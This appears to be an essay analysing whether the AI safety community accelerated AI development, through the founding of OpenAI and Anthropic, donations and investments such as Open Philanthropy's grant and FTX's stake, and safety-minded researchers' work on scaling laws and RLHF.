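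Musk had good reason to emphasise his own role, since he was asking for more than $150 billion on the ground that others had stolen the charity he helped to start. The other founders remembered it differently. Musk claimed a central role in recruiting Sutskever, but Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, disagreed, Local News Matters reported. Brockman also recalled that Altman was around far more often than Musk in the early days, according to Lopatto and Field (2026) in The Verge. The court did not decide who was right. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

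The rival accounts and the older emails agree that OpenAI's leaders feared Hassabis. Lopatto and Field described him as a constant figure of fear for Musk and others leading the company. In an email to Musk and Altman, included in The Tech Emails Files, Sutskever shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship." In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI, Musk told Altman that it had no chance of being relevant and that humanity's future was unfortunately in Hassabis's hands.

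So the foundings were not independent. If the introduction to Thiel brought DeepMind forward, it also brought forward Google's ownership of DeepMind, which frightened OpenAI's founders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the introduction there was a 40% chance that Google would not have owned a lab like DeepMind by 2015, and that if Google had owned no such lab, there was a 50% chance that nobody would have founded OpenAI that year. The introduction then raised the chance of OpenAI starting when it did by 20 percentage points, on top of any contribution from Bostrom's book or the Puerto Rico conference. A defender of the replaceability argument who considers each lab separately, taking the earlier ones as given, will miss this effect.

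OpenAI's founders could have started an AI company for ordinary reasons, since Altman had been interested in AI since he was a student and Musk has started companies in several industries. But profit doesn't explain why they chose a nonprofit, or why they thought it urgent to build AGI before Google did. Both make sense if they expected AGI to give its owner enormous power or to escape control. Musk could have got that fear elsewhere (he invoked *The Terminator* in court), but by 2015 Bostrom and Yudkowsky had turned it into a detailed argument that a serious investor could repeat. OpenAI probably wouldn't have been founded as a nonprofit in 2015 without the safety community's ideas, though it depended much less on any single person in the community.

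### Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky

Altman has given the community more credit than this. On 3 February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (post copied in full in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

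Altman's post is weak evidence of what would have happened without Yudkowsky, though critics of the safety community often quote it and Altman was present at OpenAI's founding. He was not a party to DeepMind's first funding round, so his claim about it was secondhand. He was also writing more than seven years after OpenAI's founding, about a man who had spent the previous months telling the public that Altman's work would end in disaster. Telling such a critic that he had started it all is a good retort, and Smoking Robot read the post as one.

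Even a sincere and accurate memory of what led to a decision would not show whether it would have happened anyway. Someone can be critical to a decision that others would have reached without them. A founder who decides after reading an essay can't know whether a conversation six months later would have persuaded him instead. Musk has named a different cause for the same event, an insult from Larry Page. Both stories could be partly true, but if either influence would have been enough on its own, neither was necessary.

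Altman's email of May 2015 is better evidence because he wrote it before he had a reputation to defend on this question. In his opening argument he names Google but not Yudkowsky or Bostrom. But he began by asking whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, which hardly anyone outside the safety community was asking in 2015. This fits a modest version of his later tribute, in which the founders got the question from the safety community but gave an answer that most of the community disliked.

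### Anthropic's break with OpenAI

Anthropic is the clearest case of a lab that grew out of the safety community. Dario Amodei had ties to that community before OpenAI existed, and by 2020 he led research at OpenAI. In late 2020 and early 2021, he, his sister Daniela and a small group of colleagues left to start Anthropic. In 2022 the Amodeis described the company as a "focused research bet" by a team that already agreed on what mattered. Dario said that it should build models close to the state of the art, because studying the safety of frontier models requires having them, but that it should not race ahead of other labs.

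This explanation depends largely on the fear of catastrophe. Without that fear, the same people might still have quarrelled with Altman and left, as talented people often leave successful start-ups, but they would have had less reason to leave together or to describe the venture as safety research. The list of early investors also shows that the first money came largely from people who shared their concern. Anthropic probably would not exist without the safety community.

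But without Anthropic, its founders would still have worked somewhere, and if they had stayed at OpenAI, it would have kept some of its best researchers. By 2021 other people were also starting companies to build large language models, systems that learn to predict text and can then answer questions or write. Cohere had opened in Toronto in 2019, and its founders included a co-author of one of Google's most important AI papers. Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021, and Mistral followed in Paris in 2023. The founders of these companies didn't need the safety community to tell them that the technology was worth money. So Anthropic owes the most to the community, but it also started when a gap in the market would have been easiest for someone else to fill. It is less clear that a lab as strong as Anthropic would have filled it, since none of those three companies became one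 of the leaders.

### Deep learning outside the safety community

The people who started the labs worked with methods that others had developed. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on examples, had been a minority interest for decades when Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered an image-recognition contest in 2012. Their network picked five of a thousand possible labels for each photograph, and the right one was missing about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up. They had trained it in less than a week on two video-game graphics cards. After that, training a larger network was an obvious thing to try for anyone with a bigger computer.

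Google already had a neural network project, which Andrew Ng, Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado had started in 2011 and which became Google Brain. In 2012 its researchers reported a network that used 16,000 processor cores and learned to detect cats from unlabelled YouTube frames. Google also bought the company that Hinton and his two students had set up. Facebook opened a laboratory under Yann LeCun in 2013, and in 2014 Baidu, the Chinese search company, hired Ng to run its research, including a new laboratory in California. Ng and LeCun did not share the safety community's worry about extinction. Ng compared the fear of killer robots to a fear of overpopulation on Mars, and LeCun has dismissed such fears for years.

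Researchers at these laboratories were also exploring scaling up, the idea that helped OpenAI and Anthropic most. In 2017 a team at Baidu led by Joel Hestness showed that error falls predictably as training data grows, for translation, speech, images and text. OpenAI published its better-known version in January 2020. Amodei has said that he first saw the benefits of scale while working on speech recognition at Baidu, before he joined Google and then OpenAI. Also in 2017, eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models, as a way to improve machine translation.

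The falling price of computation also tends to limit how long the discovery could be delayed. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, writing for the research group Epoch, estimated that the computation a dollar buys from graphics chips had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006. At that rate, an experiment that costs $8 million today costs $2 million in five years and $500,000 in ten. If the first people who can afford it hold back, more and more others will be able to afford it. This argument is strongest for the years before 2022. Since then, the boom that the labs set off has funded much of the investment in faster chips, so a world without the labs might not have had the same chips on the same dates.

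Somebody would almost certainly have built large neural networks, including large language models, even if the safety community had never existed. Google had the transformer, the money and the staff, and by 2020 it had a capable chatbot that it chose not to release.

### Believers and ordinary companies

Commercial interest in neural networks does not imply that anybody would have founded an organisation to build AGI in 2010 or 2015. Google, Facebook and Baidu wanted better search, photo tagging, translation and speech recognition. A company with such aims spends more on a network when it expects a better product, whereas a founder who believes that AGI is possible and will be the most important invention in history will spend well before any product is in sight.

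One argument based on this is that believers led the pursuit of AGI and ordinary commercial incentives followed. DeepMind had no product to sell when Thiel invested. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and could not promise anyone a return. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued similarly in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors. He wrote that OpenAI was betting on scale when richer laboratories would not, and that Google Brain was too practical to do so. If so, commercial laboratories would have made the same progress later, in smaller steps that each paid for the next.

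The argument is persuasive about timing, but it gives the safety community too much credit if it treats belief in AGI as the community's invention. Alan Turing discussed machine thought in 1950, and the founders of AI as a field hoped for general intelligence within a generation. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience before most people had heard of Yudkowsky. Vicarious, founded in California in 2010, also aimed at human-level AI, though it drew on some of the same investors. By Musk's account of their quarrel, Page looked forward to digital minds without any prompting from people who feared them. Page also controlled one of the richest companies in the world, and his enthusiasm might have led Google to aim at AGI even if it had never bought DeepMind.

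The effects of faith in AGI and fear of it are also hard to tell apart. In a message quoted under *OpenAI Email Archives*, Brockman hoped to make the field about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He could have got that goal from Bostrom, from science fiction or from his own optimism. The safety community's particular contribution was the belief that whoever built AGI first would decide how it went for everyone else, which gave people who feared AGI a reason to build it themselves. Without that belief, there would probably still have been AGI projects by the late 2010s, but fewer, and most of them inside large companies. Whether such a field would have moved more slowly depends on how much the separate labs sped up one another and the large companies, which we can't tell from their foundings alone.

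### Counting harms and benefits by the same rule

By 2026 some people in the safety community were willing to count the labs among the harms the community had done. In March of that year Asya Bergal, a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving, published *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* on LessWrong. Capacity-building here means recruiting and training people to work on catastrophic risks, for example through university groups, workshops and books. Bergal thought this work had done a great deal of good, and she relied mostly on evidence about people's careers.

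One commenter replied that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, in a loose sense, results of capacity-building work on existential risk. The commenter wrote that such work "has probably been strongly net negative to date" if the labs are counted, though it wasn't clear that they should be.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that this was not obvious but was "pretty plausible". He objected, however, that anyone who counts indirect effects broadly enough to blame the community for all the labs must count its benefits just as broadly. He listed its public record of having worried about AI for a long time and for altruistic reasons, and its position as one of the few places people turn to when they want to know what to do about AI. These benefits might outweigh the harm from acceleration.

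Another participant found the commenter's case unpersuasive for reasons close to Habryka's. Their intuition was that without the acceleration, society would not have gained much useful time to address the risks, because it would have faced them "more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare". Slower progress would have meant more time overall, so the participant presumably meant that years in which nobody sees the danger are of little use. This assumes that the movement both sped up AI and alerted people to the danger, and that the second effect was larger.

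Habryka has a point, since it would be odd to trace OpenAI back to *Superintelligence* but not government interest in AI safety. But his rule doesn't settle the movement's net effect, and both sides compare against a world without the whole movement, which no funder or writer could have chosen. In an appendix to the original post, Bergal suggested judging capacity-building by individual interventions, and Habryka came close to this when he predicted that some kinds would turn out very good and others very bad. Roughly, the bad kind moves people into places where the incentives favor building more powerful AI, and the good kind puts people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on.

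On that division, the benefits Habryka listed are a weak defense of the partnerships. A public record of concern and a reputation for clear thinking come from writing and argument, and the community could have had both without introducing a founder to an investor or recommending a lab. The benefits of the writing are harder to separate from its harms. Bostrom could not have published a book that alerted governments and the public to superintelligence while keeping it from Musk, and a warning that a technology may decide the future will always interest some people who want to control that future.

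## Money: whether safety-minded funding displaced other funding

Money should be the easiest contribution to replace, because a safety-minded donor's dollar buys the same computer chips as anyone else's. If another backer would have paid instead, the donor's money displaces that backer's, and the lab's total hardly changes. Moskovitz and Tallinn, who paid for much of the early work at OpenAI and Anthropic, both think roughly this happened. Outsiders can now check part of this claim against tax filings, private emails and sworn testimony that have come out since 2023 through news reporting and the lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI.

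### What a lab does when a funder declines

Suppose a lab that spends $4 million a month expects $10 million from a donor, who then declines. If another donor gives the same sum in the same quarter, the first donor's money would have fully displaced the second's. The research continues as before, and the lab loses only the time its leaders spent looking for the money.

If nobody replaces the missing donation, the lab will run out of money two and a half months earlier than planned, but it can seek its next investment round that much sooner. It will have less to show investors, so the founders will probably have to sell a larger share of the company for the same sum. This hurts the founders but need not slow the research, and it can even speed it up if the earlier round is much larger than the donation.

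The lab can also accept terms it would otherwise have refused, such as a contract that ties it to one computing supplier, or a board seat for an investor who wants a product soon. Building a product takes engineers away from research, which slows the lab for a while, but the revenue may later pay for larger models.

A lab without safety-minded funding can also spend less. This is the only response that reliably slows a lab, and how much depends on what the lab cuts. A lab that gives up a robotics project to protect its language models may lose nothing that matters for AGI.

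### How much of the $1 billion OpenAI received

What OpenAI would have done without Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $30 million depends on how much other money it had available. Its founding donors had pledged $1 billion, but most of that never arrived, so the grant was larger relative to OpenAI's other funding than the pledges suggest. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023) added up the tax filings and found that the nonprofit had received $133.2 million in donations from its founding through 2021, most of it before OpenAI launched its for-profit arm in 2019. One of the named donors, YC Research, had given nothing. OpenAI (2024) later published consistent figures of less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

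Open Philanthropy's grant was therefore about 23% of the donations OpenAI received in that period, not 3%. Other donors gave about $103 million, including some people who had pledged nothing in 2015.

The grant was also large relative to OpenAI's spending. Open Philanthropy paid it in three instalments of $10 million, in 2017, 2018 and 2019. The first was more than OpenAI's cloud computing bill for 2017, which TechCrunch put at $7.9 million. The second was about a fifth of the nonprofit's 2018 expenses, which were $51 million according to Fortune (2026).

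Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk proposed the $1 billion figure, emailing them that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", and promised to cover whatever nobody else provided. As long as he kept that promise, other people's donations almost entirely displaced money he would otherwise have given.

Musk kept his funding pledge to OpenAI for less than two years. In September 2017, during a dispute over control of a planned for-profit company, he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until his co-founders made a firm commitment to stay. Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter, The Mendocino Voice reported from Altman's testimony in 2026. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs in the meantime. Altman told the court that OpenAI had "an extremely short runway of cash", and that it had hoped to raise $100 million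 in 2018 but got just under $50 million, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The main donors included Good Ventures, which is Moskovitz's foundation, and Alameda Research, which was Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

The grant became harder to replace after Open Philanthropy had agreed to it. In March 2017, a billionaire had promised to cover any shortfall in OpenAI's funding. A year later he had left, and the second instalment was about a fifth of what OpenAI raised. Open Philanthropy could hardly have foreseen this, but a funder who commits to three years of payments should allow for the chance that other funding will run out.

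### Moskovitz's counterfactual

Moskovitz gave his account in forum comments in March 2023, after rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky. He was sure that OpenAI would have started without the grant. He thought it would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have raised money again and created its for-profit arm before 2019. He also thought it possible that the first donors would have given more.

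Moskovitz also disputed that OpenAI had needed the money badly enough to sell a board seat for it. He wrote that young companies normally give seats to major backers, and he recalled Altman's attitude as "we'd love to have you. no worries if not". That may well describe early 2017, but OpenAI probably needed money more by the end of the year.

The first donors seem unlikely to have given more once Musk had stopped paying. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints Brockman's notes on a November 2017 conversation in which Musk complains that he has ended up giving 70% of the cash, that people whose names are on the website have not contributed, and that "dustin donated but doesn't even show up personally". Musk also said he had tried hard to win over Bill Gates, who had not even visited the office. Musk had a reason to make fundraising sound hopeless, since he wanted OpenAI to join Tesla,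 but the disappointing total for 2018 suggests he was roughly right about donations.

On investment, though, the record supports Moskovitz. In July 2017, four months after the grant, Brockman told Musk in an email that OpenAI (2024) released that OpenAI should be a nonprofit until the end of that year and a for-profit from 2018. In January 2018 he reported that the people he had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite for investments". Hoffman's foundation put $50 million into the for-profit venture, according to TechCrunch. Vinod Khosla, a Silicon Valley investor, put in another $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion.

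Musk's withdrawal is also the closest thing to an experiment on how OpenAI would respond to losing a donor. He had been giving $20 million a year, twice as much as Open Philanthropy. OpenAI turned to Hoffman, looked for new donors, missed its target and went ahead with the for-profit plan. Its cloud computing bill still nearly quadrupled, from $7.9 million in 2017 to $30.6 million in 2018. If OpenAI could grow like that after losing Musk, it could surely have survived without Open Philanthropy, although losing both within a year would have been harder because Open Philanthropy's money helped it absorb the loss of Musk's. Musk made the opposite claim about his own role. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported his testimony that he had contributed his reputation and ideas as well as money, and that "Without me, it would not exist".

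### The urn

A commenter who replied to Moskovitz was less sure that OpenAI would have reached its 2019 deal with Microsoft, which invested about $1 billion that July. The commenter argued that cutting-edge research is unpredictable. If an expensive experiment disappoints, whether the researchers adjust it and try again or give up may depend on how much money they have left. A nonprofit that ran out of money before it had an impressive result might have had to compete with many other start-ups for investors.

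The commenter compared this to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a winning ball, which stands for a very impressive model. After *n* draws, the chance of at least one winner is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

A lab with $100 million has a 63.4% chance of a winner. Another $30 million raises this to 72.9%, a gain of about 9.5 percentage points. A lab with $1 billion has only about a 0.004% chance that all its draws fail, so another $30 million raises its chance of a winner by only about 0.001 percentage points.

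The commenter said the effect must be small if OpenAI had access to far more than $30 million. Moskovitz thought it did, replying that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on "up to $1B" in grants from its original funders. But OpenAI received about $103 million apart from Open Philanthropy's grant, so the first case is much closer to what happened. On that figure, the grant would have raised OpenAI's chance of a winning ball by 9.2 percentage points.

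That figure assumes that nobody would have replaced any of the grant. If other funders would have supplied three quarters of it, the grant paid for only seven and a half extra draws, and the gain falls to about 2 points. The 1% chance is also invented, and nobody knows the true odds.

Moskovitz had a better objection, which was that the urn treats success as all or nothing, as if OpenAI had to produce a model worth $1 billion before its money ran out. He pointed out that OpenAI only had to raise another $30 million, at any valuation, to keep going until it had the more impressive model. He had been a board member at Vicarious, a pure research lab, and wrote that each of its many funding rounds had taken somebody who was excited about the story, plus some smaller milestones.

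He is probably right that OpenAI could have done the same. It had Sutskever, and in August 2017 its software beat leading professionals in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. But Vicarious kept raising money without becoming a leading lab. Its example shows that a respected research group can survive, which hardly anyone doubts in OpenAI's case, and is weaker evidence of how fast OpenAI would have moved with less money.

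### Whether more money made OpenAI faster

The founders made conflicting remarks about this. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics chips within a month or two. In July he wanted to go from 600 chips to 5,000, which he thought would cost at most about $18 million over the next year. One instalment of the grant would have covered more than half of that cost.

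In the same July email he wrote that the lab was "now bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas". But Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing people over pay and almost nothing else. If that was right, the lab was short of people partly because it was short of money.

In November 2017, two months after Musk stopped paying, Brockman wrote in his private notes that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster." This is the most helpful line for defenders of the grant, but he seems to have been drafting what to tell Musk, with whom he was still negotiating. Just before that line, he wrote that OpenAI might need up to $150 million for 2018, and OpenAI then raised a third of that.

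OpenAI spent about $4.25 million a month in 2018. At that rate, the first two instalments paid for a little under five months. The third mattered much less, because by then investors were arriving. I roughly estimate that if nobody had replaced the first two and OpenAI had slowed in proportion, it would have reached its 2019 results about five months late. If others had replaced three quarters of the money, the delay would have been about five weeks.

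Either estimate of the delay could be too long or too short. OpenAI might have cut the work that mattered least to later progress, which would have made the delay shorter. In 2017, Dota used a great deal of its computing and another team was training a robot hand, while the language models that made OpenAI famous came from a different line of research. But Brockman expected the game and the robot hand to help the lab raise more money, so cutting them might have lost OpenAI more than it saved. The calculation also covers only one lab's progress, and the world would have got powerful AI five weeks later only if nobody else had used those weeks to catch up.

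### An earlier for-profit arm would also have mattered

Moskovitz said the grant had basically no effect on acceleration. But he also thought that without it, OpenAI would most likely have taken investors' money earlier. That would have changed how OpenAI developed, so the grant had no effect on speed only if the gains and losses in speed from that change would have cancelled out.

Without the grant, OpenAI might have set up a for-profit arm in mid-2018 and sold shares to investors who, by Brockman's account, were already willing to buy. It might then have had more to spend on computing in late 2018 than it did. In that case, the grant slowed OpenAI down by letting it delay the for-profit arm, which would match Moskovitz's hope that taking part had slowed acceleration.

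But an early round might have been small. OpenAI did not announce its language model GPT-2 until February 2019, and Microsoft might have offered much less than $1 billion if it had invested a year sooner. With less money, OpenAI would also have been in a weaker position against Musk. In autumn 2017 he had demanded majority ownership and initial control of the proposed company. He later suggested that OpenAI join Tesla, which he said would immediately give it a $1 billion budget. The founders refused both. The $10 million a year probably did not give them the confidence to refuse, but a lab that could barely pay its staff might have found it harder to do so.

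Even a few more months of OpenAI as a pure nonprofit may have had some value for people who worry about commercial pressure as well as speed. But OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, two years into the three-year grant.

### Tallinn and the money that doesn't care

Jaan Tallinn wanted his money to displace other funding. A four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in March 2009 convinced him of the danger, and he went on to invest more than $100 million in over a hundred start-ups, including DeepMind and Anthropic. In an April 2023 Semafor interview, *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he explained that he hoped to take the place of "money that doesn't care".

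The strategy of displacing other investors works if a company is selling a fixed stake. When Tallinn buys a tenth of the round, other investors buy that much less, the company raises the same amount, and one of its owners now worries about catastrophe. If the company instead enlarges the round to include him, the others invest as much as they would have anyway, and his money pays for more research. An investor often can't tell which has happened.

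As DeepMind grew, safety-minded funding became more likely to displace other funding. Tallinn invested after Thiel's fund, when the company had a well-known backer and could more easily have found others. Musk also invested early, as Remmelt noted. So Tallinn's money probably did little to speed DeepMind up, though for the same reason the company had little need to please him. His stake was small, but he also sat on the board.

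In 2023 Tallinn told Semafor that the strategy, which he called "Plan A", had failed. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had just organised a public letter asking labs to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. Neither Anthropic nor the other labs he had funded signed it. He complained of people who were worried in private but avoided any public step to address the problem. He was disappointed mainly by his lack of influence over the labs, and has not conceded that they would have been much slower without him.

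He has since defended his policy of, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He told critics that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, that he can give away more when he is richer, and that the world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares should be worth most. The shares are therefore a kind of insurance, but he admitted that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the insurance may pay out too late if powerful AI arrives very soon.

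Tallinn also conceded that the criticism was fair if one judges his choice as a policy that similar investors share, and he named Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute as following much the same policy. A lab that loses one safety-minded investor can turn to another, but not if they all decline for the same reason. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk on the same forums, was one of those who turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval, take part in something he thought increased the danger, or become biased in the company's favour.

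### Anthropic's first two rounds

Anthropic is the lab whose early money came most clearly from the safety community. Safety-minded investors, including Tallinn and Moskovitz, probably supplied most of its $124 million first round in 2021. However, Anthropic didn't announce how much each investor gave, and Eric Schmidt, who was not part of the safety community, also invested.

FTX put in $500 million, or 86%, of the $580 million Anthropic raised in its second round in 2022. Even if FTX is the only investor counted as safety-minded, safety-minded funding made up 71% of the $704 million Anthropic raised in its first two rounds.

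Tallinn believes that in most alternative worlds venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start. He thinks that the founders could have raised as much as they did, perhaps at a higher valuation, but that they did not want the profit motive to play a large part in their early strategy. One of his critics accepted that venture capitalists would probably have supplied a few hundred million dollars even before ChatGPT.

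Other companies' funding rounds support this for 2021 but less well for 2022. Cohere raised $125 million in February 2022 from investors led by Tiger Global, which had no special interest in AI risk. Inflection, run by a DeepMind co-founder, raised $225 million that spring. Anthropic had a stronger research team than most of its competitors, and ordinary investors would plausibly have given it the $124 million it raised in 2021. But the $500 million it got from a single investor in 2022 was more than twice Inflection's whole round.

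FTX's money was therefore the hardest to replace, but the usual defence, that investment buys access, applies least to it. Bankman-Fried's shares carried no votes, so FTX gained little formal influence. An ordinary investor who wanted a say in the company might have been a worse influence on it, but that doesn't make FTX's purchase an example of money buying access.

By April 2023, Anthropic had received about $300 million from Google, Semafor reported, and many more investors were interested after the success of ChatGPT. Without FTX's money, then, Anthropic might have had several hundred million dollars less for up to a year. It could have filled some of the gap with venture capital, on terms its founders disliked. Its research would probably have been delayed by months, longer than OpenAI's would have been without Open Philanthropy's grant but much less than a year.

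Tallinn had another worry in 2021. He was pleased that a company focused on safety was starting, but he told Semafor, "On the other hand, this is proliferation". If his money completely displaced other funding and the company would have started without him, the worry would remain, but he could not have prevented the proliferation by refusing to invest.

Moskovitz, who became a board observer at Anthropic, has also sounded less settled than he did in 2023. In Stratechery's October 2025 *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, he brought up his ties to the two labs himself and described a "super real tension" over whether creating new capabilities also means creating dangerous ones. He said he did not feel he had resolved it.

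### Why today's money is a poor guide

Anthropic has since raised tens of billions of dollars from Amazon, Google and others, and by April 2026 OpenAI's valuation was approaching $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg. If a safety-minded investor pulls out of a funding round at either company now, another investor will buy the shares within days. The safety-minded investor's money therefore almost entirely displaces other funding and adds almost nothing to the lab's speed.

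Investors in 2018 did not know what investors know today, so OpenAI might not have been able to find another $30 million in its early years, even though it can now find a thousand times as much. Khosla told Fortune (2026) that his $50 million investment was twice as large as any other first investment he had made in 40 years. Musk, who had raised enormous sums for Tesla, told Brockman that people would "run to the hills" when they saw that OpenAI wanted $10 billion. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported Altman's testimony that Musk's departure raised questions about whether OpenAI could raise money at all.

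Investors changed their minds largely because of what the labs built. GPT-2 appeared a month before OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, so donations had paid for much of the work behind it. In the Stratechery interview, Moskovitz said that researchers who had worried about GPT-2's release would call it "the starting gun" of the race. Donations, including his own, helped OpenAI reach that point, and they were much scarcer than the money that followed.

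## People: what safety-minded staff added to the labs' progress

Much of OpenAI's early money went on salaries, and some of the people who drew them had joined because they feared what the lab was trying to build. Ryan Greenblatt thinks these people mattered far more than the money. In July 2023, in a comment under Remmelt's post, he estimated that staff with effective altruist or longtermist motives had brought powerful AI forward by 6 months to 3 years. (Longtermists give great weight to how present actions affect future generations.)

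Greenblatt was not confident about this, and said others he talked to tended to think the speed-up was smaller. He also wrote that the 2017 grant had not caused most of these people to join OpenAI or stay there. Laing replied that if the speed-up was anywhere near that large, the grant looked worse than he had thought. Laing's concern is reasonable even if the grant attracted only a few of them. A tenth of Greenblatt's estimated speed-up would be 18 days to more than three months, which is comparable to what the grant's money may have contributed.

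The estimate is Greenblatt's judgement. He didn't explain how he reached it, or say whether he was imagining that these people had vanished from AI or that other researchers had taken their jobs. If the whole field had been six months behind in the month he wrote, ChatGPT would have been a few weeks old and GPT-4 would not have been out. If it had been three years behind, GPT-3 would have been new. A six-month delay is easy to believe, since the group included some of OpenAI's leading researchers, but a three-year delay is much harder to believe because it assumes that nobody else would have filled the gap for years.

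### Which hires a lab can replace

A lab can easily replace an engineer when many applicants are nearly as good. Suppose the best candidate for a job would do 100 units of useful work a year and the runner-up 97. If the best candidate declines, the lab loses 3 units, so r, the share of the work that still gets done, is 0.97. For a rare skill, the runner-up might do only 40 units, and r falls to 0.4. Delay also lowers r, because a runner-up who does 97 units a year but takes eight months to find will do only about 32 in the first year.

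All this assumes that the lab has one vacancy and at least two people who could fill it. A lab with more vacancies than good applicants would hire the runner-up too, so a safety-minded recruit displaces nobody and r is 0. OpenAI may have been in this position in July 2017, when Sutskever complained that it was short of smart people. A famous lab with many applicants to choose from is more like the first example, at least for ordinary engineering jobs.

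A lab's first researchers also decide what everyone else will work on. They choose the experiments, write software that later staff build on, and persuade their friends to join. An equally capable replacement might have spent the computing budget on robotics. By the time a lab hires its thousandth researcher, it has a direction and the tools to follow it, so one more good researcher mostly helps it go slightly faster. OpenAI had only about a hundred employees at the start of 2020, so a few people could change its course.

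### Scaling up language models

OpenAI's work on scale is where safety-minded staff most plausibly had a large effect. In January 2020 ten of its researchers published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which describes how a language model's errors shrink as the model, its training data and its computing budget grow. For a model with *N* parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and plenty of data, they found that

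L = (N₀ / N)^0.076

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and *N₀* is a constant. Each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a cut of about 16%.

Hestness's team at Baidu had found similar regularities in 2017, and a group at MIT published more in 2019. The OpenAI researchers also worked out how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. DeepMind showed in 2022 that this division put too much into the larger model, but the researchers had given OpenAI's managers a forecast of what they would get for their money before spending it.

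OpenAI then trained GPT-3 and described it in a paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote both papers, and within about a year all four had left to help found Anthropic.

Other companies were also building larger models. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019. Nvidia reached 8.3 billion that August, Google 11 billion in October, and Microsoft 17 billion in February 2020. That is an elevenfold increase in a year. At that pace, another company would have trained a model as large as GPT-3 by early 2021, about nine months after OpenAI did.

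Other companies took between about seven and fifteen months to copy GPT-3. DeepMind trained a larger model by the end of 2020, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, released a slightly larger one in August 2021. Without OpenAI, they would probably have taken longer. They had all seen GPT-2, which Amodei also helped to write up, so their models are not good evidence of what they would have done on their own. GPT-3 also took several million dollars' worth of computing when nobody had a product that would earn the money back, and its results showed these companies that the money would not be wasted. A reasonable guess is that they would have taken one to two years without an example to copy.

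Safety-minded staff weren't responsible for all of that lead. Alec Radford and Sutskever had started the GPT series in 2018, and Sutskever had been asking for much bigger computers since at least 2017. OpenAI would probably have trained something like GPT-3 without Amodei's group, though later or less boldly. It is also debatable how many of the group count as safety-minded. Kaplan and McCandlish were physicists, and may have wanted to find a simple law in messy data whether or not they worried about extinction.

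If the group accounted for a third to a half of a lead of one to two years, it brought GPT-3 forward by four months to a year. This is only an informed guess, but it shows that the lower part of Greenblatt's range is plausible. The estimate would overstate the effect on powerful AI if the other companies later caught up. Its baseline might also be wrong. Amodei came to OpenAI from Google, and if he had stayed there and convinced his managers, a much richer company might have scaled up first.

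### Human feedback and ChatGPT

Safety researchers also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In RLHF, people choose the better of two outputs from a system, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Legg and colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind used this method to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, with about 900 human judgements.

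Safety-minded researchers worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because they wanted a way to train machines for goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. Other academics had trained simple agents on human feedback since at least 2008, so the basic idea did not come from the safety community, but its researchers spent years making it work on language models. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalled that an early attempt with Radford in 2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished the first version for language models in 2019, and other OpenAI staff later turned the method into products. OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

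Christiano offered what he called a wild guess about his own effect. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, but not among the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is just over four days.

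He put it so low for two main reasons. Developers could get nearly the same results with supervised learning, which trains a model to imitate examples of good answers. And as RLHF became more valuable commercially, it became more certain that someone would develop it anyway.

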